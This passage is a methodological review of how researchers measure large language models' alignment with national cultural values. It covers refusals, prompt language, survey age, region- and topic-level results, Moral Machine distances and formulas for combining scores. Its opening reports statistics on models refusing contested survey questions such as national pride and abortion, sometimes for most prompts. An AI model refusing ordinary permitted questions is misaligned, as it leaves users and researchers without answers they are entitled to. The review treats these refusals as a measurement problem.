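Models are most likely to refuse the questions on which cultures differ most. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, models gave a usable reply to 93.5% of about 308,000 prompts, with the lowest rates for national pride and abortion, both on the traditional–secular axis. When asked to reply from a human's perspective, GPT-4 gave usable replies to 92% of the Japanese prompts but only 36% of the Persian ones. A gap for Iran could therefore be based on only about a third of the replies, which are probably not a random sample.

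Nguyen and Ahmad reject filling in a refused answer with the midpoint of the scale, because it makes a missing answer look like a stable one. Only to illustrate, they tried it for AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-language model that refused to answer the question about national pride. The model ended up near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the survey's wording. The new wording made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is, the ratio fell to 0.95.

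When a model refuses a question, it is better to drop that question for both the model and the respondents, as Daryani and colleagues do when survey data are missing, and to report how many questions remain. It also helps to calculate the gap twice, with the lowest and then the highest possible answer in place of the refusal. If an axis from 0 to 1 has five equally weighted indicators, the model's position can vary by 0.2 depending on which answer replaces a single refusal. A gap of 0.30 remains if the two calculations give 0.22 and 0.42, but a gap of 0.10 might not be real if they give −0.04 and 0.16.

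### Prompt language

Changing the language of a prompt can change the answers without making them more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match with a country's views in over 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. However, they suggest that prompting in Spanish may produce answers that reflect the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries instead of the views of one country. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, naming the country helped more than translating the prompt, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

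A model's fluency in a language does not guarantee that it knows the speakers' values. Rystrøm and colleagues tested models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local values better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did not show this pattern consistently.

The effect of language also depends on the topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics and found that a difference between two languages on one topic could narrow or reverse on another. A single correction for each language would not work, so researchers have to check the effect on each axis separately.

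Translation can also change what a survey question means. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the WVS question about casual sex became a question about sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. If a researcher asks a model in English how Egyptians would answer, and compares the result with Egyptians' replies to the Arabic question, a gap between them may come from the translation. The remedy is to test the model with both the English wording and the wording the respondents saw. A gap that appears with both is more likely to be real.

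### The age of the survey

Because the survey data are several years old, a model could be right about a country today and still appear wrong. This is a bigger problem for countries that are changing faster. Daryani and colleagues class a country as stable if it moved less than 0.13 per decade on their map, and only four of their 40 countries were stable. A country that kept moving in one direction at 0.13 per decade would be about 0.10 from its 2018 position by 2026. That is about half the average error of the four models they tested, so this change could explain a good part of a typical gap.

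However, the models do not seem to be ahead of the surveys. For each country, Daryani and colleagues found the survey wave closest to a model's answer to a prompt that gave no year. On average, that wave was 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude) older than the latest one. These figures probably exaggerate the lag. The latest wave is the newest possible match, so the method cannot show that a model is ahead, and random errors alone would produce some lag.

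The direction of a gap helps to show whether it comes from the model or from an out-of-date survey. If a country has been growing more secular and the model portrays it as more secular than the survey did, the model may simply be more up to date, as long as the gap is smaller than the expected change since the survey. If the model portrays the same country as more traditional than the survey did, a newer survey would probably show a larger gap.

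## Documented cases of agreement on one axis and not on another

### EthosGPT

EthosGPT makes the case against a single score most directly, because Zhang graded GPT-4 separately on each axis. GPT-4 answered each of the ten questions once for each of the 126 societies, giving 1,260 answers. Zhang converted them into positions on the two axes, squared their differences from the survey positions and averaged the squares within each of eight regions. The grades for five of the regions show the range of results:

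| Region | Traditional–secular | Survival–self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | Good | Moderate mismatch |
| Catholic Europe | Moderate mismatch | Strong |
| English-speaking | Mixed | Good |
| Protestant Europe | Strong | Mixed |
| Confucian | Poor | Poor |

African-Islamic countries and Catholic Europe have opposite patterns. The Confucian region, which covers East Asian societies, is the only one where averaging the two grades would lose no information.

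Zhang began EthosGPT as a four-week project for an AI governance course, and its evidence is thin in places. With only one answer per question and country, we can't tell how much GPT-4's answers would vary between runs or wordings. Averaging over a region doesn't remove this noise, because Zhang squares the errors first, so positive and negative errors can't cancel.

The noise may be worse on the survival–self-expression axis. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists only two to four answer options for four of that axis's five indicators. A country average of 1.7 on the two-point trust question, for example, is at least 0.3 from either answer, almost a third of the scale.

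The grades are also relative. A "good" region is one where GPT-4 did well compared with other regions, not necessarily one where it came close to the survey. The paper describes the threshold behind the grades in two ways. On the project's page, which covers an earlier version with 107 countries, Zhang gives benchmarks for the squared error of about 0.4 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.6 on the other. If the paper's grades use similar benchmarks, a squared error of 0.5 would be too high on the first axis but acceptable on the second, so the thresholds might explain part of the contrast in Catholic Europe. They couldn't explain the contrast in African-Islamic countries, where the error would have to be below 0.4 on the first axis and above 0.6 on the second.

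Some findings differ between the two versions. The project page lists the English-speaking countries' secular-rational values as a strength of the model, but the paper grades the match there as only mixed. According to the page, Protestant Europe also exceeds the benchmarks for "alignment differences", which seems inconsistent with a grade of strong on one axis. Either the results changed as Zhang added countries, or the wording is imprecise.

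A deeper problem is that the model's positions and the survey's may not share a scale. Zhang standardises GPT-4's answers using the ends of each question's scale. If this means subtracting the midpoint and dividing by half the scale's length, an answer of 5 on a ten-point question about homosexuality becomes −0.11. If the survey's mean is 3.5 and its standard deviation is 3, standardising the same answer with the survey data gives +0.50. GPT-4 would look slightly less tolerant than average by the first method and clearly more tolerant by the second.

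Daryani and colleagues avoid this by processing both sets of answers the same way. Zhang's project page describes the country data as z-scores (standardised scores), but doesn't make clear whether both sets use the same average and standard deviation.

A mismatch of scales could produce a pattern like the one Zhang reports. Suppose GPT-4 places region A 0.3 too far toward self-expression and region B 0.3 too far toward survival. If the standardisation shifts all the model's positions by 0.3 toward self-expression, the gap becomes 0.6 for region A and 0 for region B. Two regions with equally large errors would then get the worst and best grades.

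Two smaller problems concern the countries. Bangladesh, Turkey, the Philippines and Ireland each appear in two regions. The overlap hardly matters for a region of 26 societies, but it could for a small one. The survey data may also be incomplete for some of the 126 countries, since Nguyen and Ahmad found only 88 with data on all ten questions.

The best-supported conclusion is that models align poorly with the Confucian region. Daryani and colleagues, who used newer models and a common scale, also found large errors for South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. The African-Islamic contrast is plausible and the thresholds don't explain it, but it needs a retest on a common scale. The finer distinctions, such as "mixed" against "good", are unreliable. Zhang's general argument about averages is arithmetic and doesn't depend on any of these grades.

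### Ten countries and twelve topics

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared models with WVS respondents topic by topic, using 146 questions. It covered five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). The researchers prompted ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, to answer as someone from each country would. They used six wordings of the prompt with each model, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

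The method is cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use to estimate the answers that a group shares. It starts by correlating each respondent's answers with everyone else's. Respondents who agree with the group get a high "competence" score and count for more:

consensus answer = sum of (competence × answer) / sum of competence

Competence here only means closeness to the majority, so a dissenter who knows the culture well would score low. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated one consensus for the people and another for the models, rounded both to the nearest option, and counted how often they matched. These are the shares of matching answers for seven of the topics, with the average of all twelve:

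| Topic | High-diversity countries | Low-diversity countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Security | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Social values and stereotypes | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Economic values | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Migration | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Average of all twelve topics | 0.50 | 0.53 |

On religion, the models matched every consensus answer in the high-diversity countries, but on economic values they matched fewer than a third in both groups of countries. The average across topics is roughly half for both groups, which doesn't describe any topic at the top or bottom of the table well.

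The models did better on security in the high-diversity countries and better on migration in the low-diversity ones. Both differences are 0.40, so they cancel in the average. However, each group has only five countries, and neither difference remains significant after correction for twelve comparisons. The contrast between religion and economics is more convincing because it appears in both groups.

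The number of answer options may explain part of the contrast between topics, since an exact match is harder with more options. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, as do most of the WVS's economic questions. But the number of options can't explain all of the contrast, because the "happiness and well-being" questions also have four and the models matched only 0.44 and 0.36 of them.

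Those questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine or a cash income, so they measure hardship rather than values. The corruption questions don't measure values either, because they cover what people believe about officials and executives. Of the two topics with the best match, only religion provides evidence about a value axis.

Even on religion, the models' answers were too uniform. A single shared pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation, meaning that models' answers match the majority view but overstate how widely people hold it. The study's design probably explains some of this, because the prompts asked how "someone" from the country would answer and the models ran at a setting that minimises randomness. The 60 sets of answers therefore did not simulate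 a population.

The best model also depended on the topic. The largest open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, came closest to the human consensus on religion and corruption, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did well on economic values, ethics and security. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each model separately, the topic still affected the results more than the choice of model did, although the smallest models tended to fit worst.

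### Debate statements in English and Chinese

A model's default answers can also match its home country on some dimensions and not on others. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo. The prompts, in English and Chinese, named no country. Each statement has a score from −2 to 2 on every Hofstede dimension it concerns. For instance, agreeing that employers shouldn't be allowed to offer unpaid internships indicates low acceptance of unequal power.

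Negru and colleagues conclude that the American models follow American values and the Chinese models follow Chinese values on all six dimensions. The comparison behind this conclusion combines the two models from each country and uses only statements on which the two pairs disagreed. That selection exaggerates the difference between the pairs. These are the average scores for all the statements, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese:

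| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

In Hofstede's data, China scores high on power distance and masculinity and low on indulgence. DeepSeek differs from China on all three. It scores lower than GPT-4.1 on acceptance of hierarchy and highest of the four models on indulgence. Negru and colleagues report no such differences for DeepSeek on the other three dimensions, or for Qwen on any of the six.

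Averaging the two Chinese models hides this disagreement. On power distance, their mean is −0.24, close to the American pair's −0.31, but DeepSeek and Qwen are 0.39 apart. On every dimension, the gap between the two models from at least one country is larger than the gap between the national averages. On uncertainty avoidance, the national averages are almost identical, at about −0.30. A claim about "Chinese models" therefore gives little help in choosing between DeepSeek and Qwen.

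Negru and colleagues suggest that the two models may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, with Qwen closer to Confucian respect for authority and DeepSeek closer to socialist equality. They also suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind, but the study doesn't test either explanation.

Switching from English to Chinese made few significant differences. One was in DeepSeek's power distance score, which fell from −0.22 to −0.43, further from the Chinese survey result. This is weaker evidence than a matched survey question would give, because Google Translate produced the Chinese text and no Chinese speaker checked it.

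The scoring has weaknesses too. The four models being tested also decided which dimensions each statement concerned and how to score it. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and accepted about 95% of the models' choices of dimension, but they often scored the statements differently from one another. Only 24 statements measure long-term orientation, and it is unclear which end of that scale is positive. The paper's definitions put immediate gratification at the positive end, but its examples give support for renewable energy a positive score as a long-term choice. The study also can't measure how large any gap is, because an average of agreement scores isn't in the same units as Hofstede's national indices.

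### The Middle East and North Africa

*I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, 2025) introduces MENAValues, a benchmark that shows how little one score can reveal even about a single region. It covers 16 countries, with 291 questions from the WVS and 573 from the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of Arab countries. Seven models answered with no assigned perspective, as an average person of a given nationality, and as an observer predicting that person's answer. They answered both in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, with and without giving reasons.

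Each model's alignment score is the average closeness of its answers to people's, where 100% is a perfect match. When the models answered without giving reasons, the scores ranged from 69.2% for Mistral-7B to 75.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zahraei and Asgari sorted the questions into four topics but didn't report a score for each topic, so the benchmark can't yet show which values the models do well on.

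The mix of questions suggests that the overall score mostly measures views on politics. Adding up the shares that Zahraei and Asgari report for each survey gives:

| Topic | Share of the 864 questions |
|---|---|
| Governance and political systems | 67% |
| Social and cultural identity | 19% |
| Individual well-being and development | 12% |
| Economic dimensions | 2% |

If every question counted equally, a model that got all the economic questions as wrong as possible would lose only about 2 points. The mix of questions also differs between countries. Seven countries, including Saudi Arabia and Algeria, have data only from the Arab Opinion Index, which contributes no economic questions. Iran and Turkey have data only from the WVS, where almost half the questions are about social and cultural identity. A difference in score between Iran and Saudi Arabia might therefore reflect the questions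 as much as the model.

Zahraei and Asgari give examples of what the models get wrong. About 92% of Jordanians wouldn't want heavy drinkers as neighbours, but Llama, answering as an average Jordanian, was comfortable with this and explained that drinking is often part of Jordanian hospitality. When it answered as an Egyptian, it mildly disagreed that young children suffer if their mother works, although 77% of Egyptians agree. These are single answers that the researchers selected to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

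The form of the question can create or remove a gap on a single indicator. National pride is an indicator on the traditional–secular axis, and 91% of Jordanians say they are very proud. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also chose "very proud" when it answered as a Jordanian. When it predicted a Jordanian's answer as an observer, it chose the second-lowest of the four levels and cited economic hardship. A study using only the observer prompt would have recorded a large error toward the secular end of the axis.

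The prompt's language can also change which countries a model tells apart. When models were prompted in English, their predictions of people's answers differed from country to country. When they were prompted in the local languages, the predictions fell into three groups, one each for Arabic, Persian and Turkish. A model that gives nearly the same answers for all the Arab countries will match some of them on a given topic and miss others, whatever its regional average.

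Asking for reasons lowered Llama's overall score by 7 points but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. The two Arabic-focused models, Fanar and ALLaM, scored below Llama, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini when answering without reasons, so training for the region did not guarantee a better match.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

Survey answers may not predict the advice that models give. Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, putting ten dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The user mentioned their country in only some prompts. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a WVS value for each country from the ratings.

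The reported gap was +1.85 for a woman's career after marriage and about +1.8 for an arranged marriage, but −0.26 for challenging a manager. These gaps would show errors in opposite directions if the figures were sound, but the survey values look wrong. Several are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, the ends of the answer scale. The paper explains these as national averages, but an average can only reach the end of a scale if everyone gives the same answer.

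Some of the question numbers also don't match their labels. The study uses Q45 for attitudes to divorce and Q71 for deference to authority, but in the WVS questionnaire Q45 is about greater respect for authority and Q71 is about confidence in the government. The gaps for individual dilemmas and countries, including an apparent reversal for Japan, are therefore unreliable.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, gave the advice about 4.6 out of 5 for personal autonomy and 3.15 for deference to authority, where 3 is neutral. The models' advice can thus strongly favour autonomy without opposing authority, and a single individualism score would hide that difference. These ratings don't show whether that combination suits users in Nigeria or Japan.

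### Which patterns recur

The better-supported contrasts involve different kinds of answers:

| Case | Kind of answers | Closer match | Poorer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic countries (Zhang) | Country-prompted | Traditional–secular axis | Survival–self-expression axis |
| Catholic Europe (Zhang) | Country-prompted | Survival–self-expression axis | Traditional–secular axis |
| Ten countries (Pothugunta and Lalor) | Country-prompted | Religion, corruption | Economic values, science |
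| DeepSeek-R1 and China (Negru and colleagues) | Default | The other three Hofstede dimensions | Power distance, masculinity, indulgence |

A mixed result is almost inevitable for default answers because they are the same whichever country they are compared with. A mixed result is more of a failure in country-prompted answers.

The most consistent finding is that models represent religion well when the prompt names a country. Pothugunta and Lalor found this across ten countries, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the country improved answers about religiosity more than answers on any other axis. Zhang's grade for Catholic Europe doesn't necessarily contradict this. The traditional–secular axis also covers national pride, abortion and respect for authority, so GPT-4 could represent the religiosity of Poles or Italians accurately and still misplace them on the axis. Gemini's answers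 about Jordanian pride suggest how that might happen. A good score for religion therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the whole axis, or vice versa.

Large errors for East Asia also recur, although Zhang's study and the one by Daryani and colleagues used the same ten indicators, so any fault in the indicators could affect both. Agreement among models isn't strong confirmation either. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what people in nine countries consider important in their culture with what three models emphasise when describing it. The models' errors across subjects such as cuisine, architecture and religious rituals were almost identical, with correlations above 0.97. These subjects aren't value axes, but the result suggests that finding the same gap in three models may be little stronger evidence than finding it in one.

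Other patterns depend on the model. DeepSeek and Qwen come from the same country but differ on half of Hofstede's dimensions. In Pothugunta and Lalor's study, the best model for religion was not the best for economics. Each cell in a region-by-axis table should therefore show the result for one named model.

The sources differ on whether models understate or overstate tolerance and self-expression in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Zhang's project page, GPT-4 under-represents self-expression values in countries such as Egypt and Morocco. Llama's answer about drinkers in Jordan errs in the opposite direction, and three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested overstated self-expression on average across 40 countries. The models may really differ, or Zhang's standardisation may have shifted GPT-4's positions. A signed gap for each country on a common scale would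 help decide between these explanations.

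## Combining axes into one number

Someone who has to rank ten models will usually want a single number for each, even when the results behind it are uneven. How much that number hides depends on the rule for combining the axes. Studies based on the Moral Machine, the online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, are a useful example because they combine six attributes into one distance, and one study includes enough detail to break that distance down by attribute.

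### A distance over six attributes

The measure comes from Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and put them to 19 models with the two options in both orders. The prompts named no country. For each attribute, they recorded how often a model spared one side: humans over pets, the larger group over the smaller, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They compared these six rates with those of the human participants, who had made about 40 million decisions:

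distance = √(sum over the six attributes of (model's rate − people's rate)²)

This is the map distance with six axes instead of two. It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, had a distance below 0.6. Jin and colleagues convert a distance of 0.6 to an average difference of 0.245 per attribute, but this is correct only if all six gaps are equal. A gap of 0.6 on one attribute and zero on the other five would give the same distance.

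The published score is then an average over languages, weighted by number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.58 in Icelandic, but the Icelandic result has almost no effect on its overall score because Icelandic has so few speakers.

The formula gives the six attributes equal weight, but they don't influence the ranking equally. Across the 19 models, the preference for sparing women correlated at 0.87 with the overall distance, compared with 0.69 for age and 0.68 for fitness. The attributes on which models differ most have the most effect on a ranking, whatever their formal weights. The worst model, GPT-4o mini, chose the same side almost every time on most attributes, while people's preferences were more moderate.

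### Splitting the distance by attribute

The squared distance is a sum with one term per attribute, so it is easy to split:

attribute's share of the squared error = (gap on that attribute)² / distance²

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports such shares for DISCA, a method for steering a model toward a country's preferences without retraining it. DISCA presents each dilemma to the model under four personas based on the country's WVS data: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and a typical citizen of any age. It averages how strongly the model favours each option across the personas, then pulls the result toward a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country. It never uses the country's Moral Machine results.

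The researchers tested seven models on 20 countries, with 310 dilemmas per country in the local language. Besides the distance, they calculated the correlation between the model's six rates and people's six rates in each country. It is high when the model's preferences are strongest on the same attributes as people's. These are the averages over the 20 countries:

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Correlation before | Correlation after | Share of squared error from group size, after |
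|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 47% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.638 | 0.571 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.346 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 21% |
| Magistral-Small | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 20% |

Llama's distance fell in every country, by 21% overall, but the correlation stayed at about zero, mainly because of the preference for sparing the larger group. Llama's average gap on this attribute was 0.594 before steering. People can't spare the larger group more than 100% of the time, so Llama must have spared it at most about 41% of the time and usually saved the smaller group. Steering reduced the gap to 0.448, which still accounted for nearly half of the squared error.

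Dao-Sy and colleagues then replaced only this rate with the human rate. The average correlation rose to 0.40, and the correlation became positive in all eight countries where it had been negative. But replacing any rate with the right answer tends to help, and they report the test only for this attribute, so the other five may also have faults. Removing the error on group size, which is almost half of the squared error, would reduce Llama's distance by only about a quarter, to about 0.49 (0.668 × √0.53), still larger than Phi-4's before any steering.

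The share of squared error that group size accounts for isn't enough to identify what is wrong with a model's answers. That share is also 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, but the model's correlation was negative in 19 countries and stayed negative in five of them after the same replacement.

Llama's poor result also depends on the test. Jin and colleagues found the closely related Llama 3.1 70B to be the best of the 19 models they tested. Dao-Sy and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B and measured how strongly it preferred the letters A and B. Either choice might have affected the result.

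### One attribute got worse

An appendix gives the average gap on every attribute for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, in percentage points:

| Attribute | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social status | 24.6 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 18.4 |
| Group size | 24.8 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 15.8 |
| Species | 20.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 10.7 |
| Age | 11.8 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| Gender | 5.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
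| Fitness | 4.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

In both models, average agreement improved on five of the six attributes but got worse on age. The decline was slight in the smaller model, where agreement on age still improved in 11 of the 20 countries. In the larger model, it improved in only two countries, and age became the attribute with the worst agreement in 14.

The distance fell for the 14B model even though its result on age got worse. By a rough measure, the squared average gap, the error on age rose by 0.036 (from 0.155² to 0.246²), while the errors on the other five attributes fell by 0.076 in total. The worse result on age therefore cancelled nearly half of the improvement elsewhere. The improvement was also uneven. Of the 120 combinations of country and attribute, 82 improved for the 7B model and 68 for the 14B model.

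It is uncertain how far the 14B model's distance fell. It fell to 0.395 from 0.468 in a separate run of the unsteered model, but from only 0.403 in unsteered answers from the same run as the personas.

### Why distance and correlation can disagree

Distance depends on the size of the errors, while correlation depends on the pattern of the preferences. Suppose people's rates on three attributes are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and a model's are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The model's order is reversed, so the correlation is −1, and the distance is 0.66. If each of the model's rates moves halfway to 0.50, they become 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. The distance falls by a quarter, to 0.49, but the order and the correlation do not change.

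Something similar probably happened to Llama. DISCA's running average pools decisions on all six attributes, so it pulls the model's preferences on species, age and group size toward one common value. This would reduce extreme errors without correcting which preferences are stronger. Llama's distance was 0.830 without the running average, so about nine-tenths of its improvement depends on the averaging.

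Dao-Sy and colleagues also tested how much they could reduce the distance just by making answers less extreme. They divided the strength of each unsteered model's preferences by 8, without adding any information about a country. On four of the seven models, this gave a smaller distance than DISCA did. Because they used the human results to find settings that worked well, this is a diagnostic and not a rival method. Still, it means that a smaller distance is weak evidence of cultural knowledge.

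A placebo test on the two Qwen2.5 models supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared the steered answers for each country with the preferences of people in a different, randomly chosen country. The answers were no closer to the preferences of people in the right country than to those of people in the wrong one. Giving DISCA another country's profile also made little difference for the 7B model, raising the distance by at most 0.003, but it raised the distance by about 0.02 for the 14B model.

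The correlation is also imprecise. With only six attributes, a single country's correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Publishing both numbers is better than publishing only one, and the six signed gaps are more informative than either.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured the same kind of distance over nine factors for 75 model configurations. The additional factors include whether the potential victims are crossing the road legally. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about 21% smaller. The trend is clear, though size explains only half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. The trend doesn't show that agreement improves on every factor, because larger models could be better on most factors and worse on one, as Qwen2.5-14B was after steering. They could also be less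 extreme.

### From the mean to the worst score

Distance is only one way to combine axes. Many of the others belong to one family, the power means. If a model has agreement scores s₁ to s_K on K axes, with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, then

power mean = (w₁ × s₁^p + … + w_K × s_K^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much a weak axis counts. With p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary weighted mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

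The imaginary models A and B show the effect. In region X, model A scores 0.80 on both axes, while model B scores 0.98 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.62 on the survival–self-expression axis:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, three-quarters on traditional–secular | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Weighted mean, three-quarters on survival–self-expression | 0.80 | 0.71 |
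| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Distance as a score (1 − distance / √2) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Worst score | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Share of cells at 0.75 or above | 100% | 50% |

The geometric mean has a reputation for punishing imbalance, but here it lowers model B's score by only 0.02. For moderate differences between axes,

geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

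For model B, the variance is 0.18², or 0.032, and the reduction is 0.032 / 1.6 = 0.02. The geometric mean falls far below the arithmetic mean only when a score is close to zero. For scores of 1.00 and 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.55 and the geometric mean is 0.32.

The choice of zero therefore affects the geometric mean. Suppose that giving every region the same middling answer earns 0.60, and a researcher rescales the scores so that 0.60 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. Model A then has 0.50 on both axes, and model B has 0.95 and 0.05. Their arithmetic means are still equal, at 0.50, but model B's geometric mean is now 0.22, even though the models' answers haven't changed. Anyone who uses a geometric mean should explain their choice of zero.

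Distance squares the gaps, so it lowers model B's score more than the geometric mean does. Squaring the scores instead raises model B's combined score because of its imbalance. A power mean with p = 2 gives model B 0.82, which puts it ahead of model A.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean is in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas from before and after the change in 2010:

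old index = (life expectancy + schooling + income) / 3

new index = (life expectancy × schooling × income)^(1/3)

Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, were among those who proposed the change to the Human Development Index (HDI) formula. Under the old formula, a country could make up for a loss on one component with an equal gain on another, however low the first already was. NYU DRI's blog post *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defends the new formula and explains that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement in it now counts. The same reasoning applies to alignment scores, because accuracy about tolerance is a poor substitute for accuracy about religion.

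NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) objected that the new method made African countries look worse. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and it falls furthest below when one component is very low. Supporters of the geometric mean wanted this effect, so the complaint isn't a strong objection to the formula, but it is a warning that part of a change in score can come from the formula alone.

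The economist Martin Ravallion made a more serious objection. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, showed that the change had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones. The cause is in the formula. A small gain in life expectancy raises the new index by

index / (3 × life expectancy score)

for each unit of gain. A low income pulls down the whole index, so the same gain in life expectancy counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one with the same life expectancy. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the formula implies that rich countries should be willing to pay about 10% of their mean income for an additional year of life expectancy, and poor countries a much smaller percentage.

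A geometric alignment score has the same side effect. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on religion in two regions, but 0.90 on tolerance in one and 0.10 in the other. The same small improvement on religion raises the first region's score three times as much as the second's (√(0.90 / 0.10) = 3). A developer trying to raise the average over regions would therefore gain more by working on religion in the region that the model already represents well. Within the second region, improving tolerance raises the score more than improving religion, as intended. But if tolerance is hard to improve there, the developer may give that region's users less attention on both axes.

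Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, replied that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion is right, because any formula that combines several scores into one implies an exchange rate between them. Calculating that rate is the simplest way to see what a combined score favours.

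But sensible trade-offs don't guarantee sensible rankings. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, found that Ravallion's preferred alternative to the HDI had more sensible trade-offs, but that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. It also shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. UNDP kept its formula, and *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) still describes the index as a geometric mean.

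### Requiring every condition at once

A stricter approach gives no credit unless every condition holds. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, apply it to individual responses in Mis-Align Bench, a benchmark covering 14 safety topics, 56 value topics and 42 cultural topics. When they built the dataset, an automatic judge could give each response one point for safety, one for values and one for cultural fit, and only a response with all three points counted as aligned.

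The benchmark's overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of misaligned responses that the checks catch and the share of aligned responses that they accept. On safety violations, a version of the TrinityX model trained further on safety data alone caught 97.6% but had a false rejection rate of 56.1%, and its published score was 63.4. The general-purpose version caught only 84.8% but had a false rejection rate of 15.8%, and its published score was 85.3. The value and culture specialists also had high false rejection rates.

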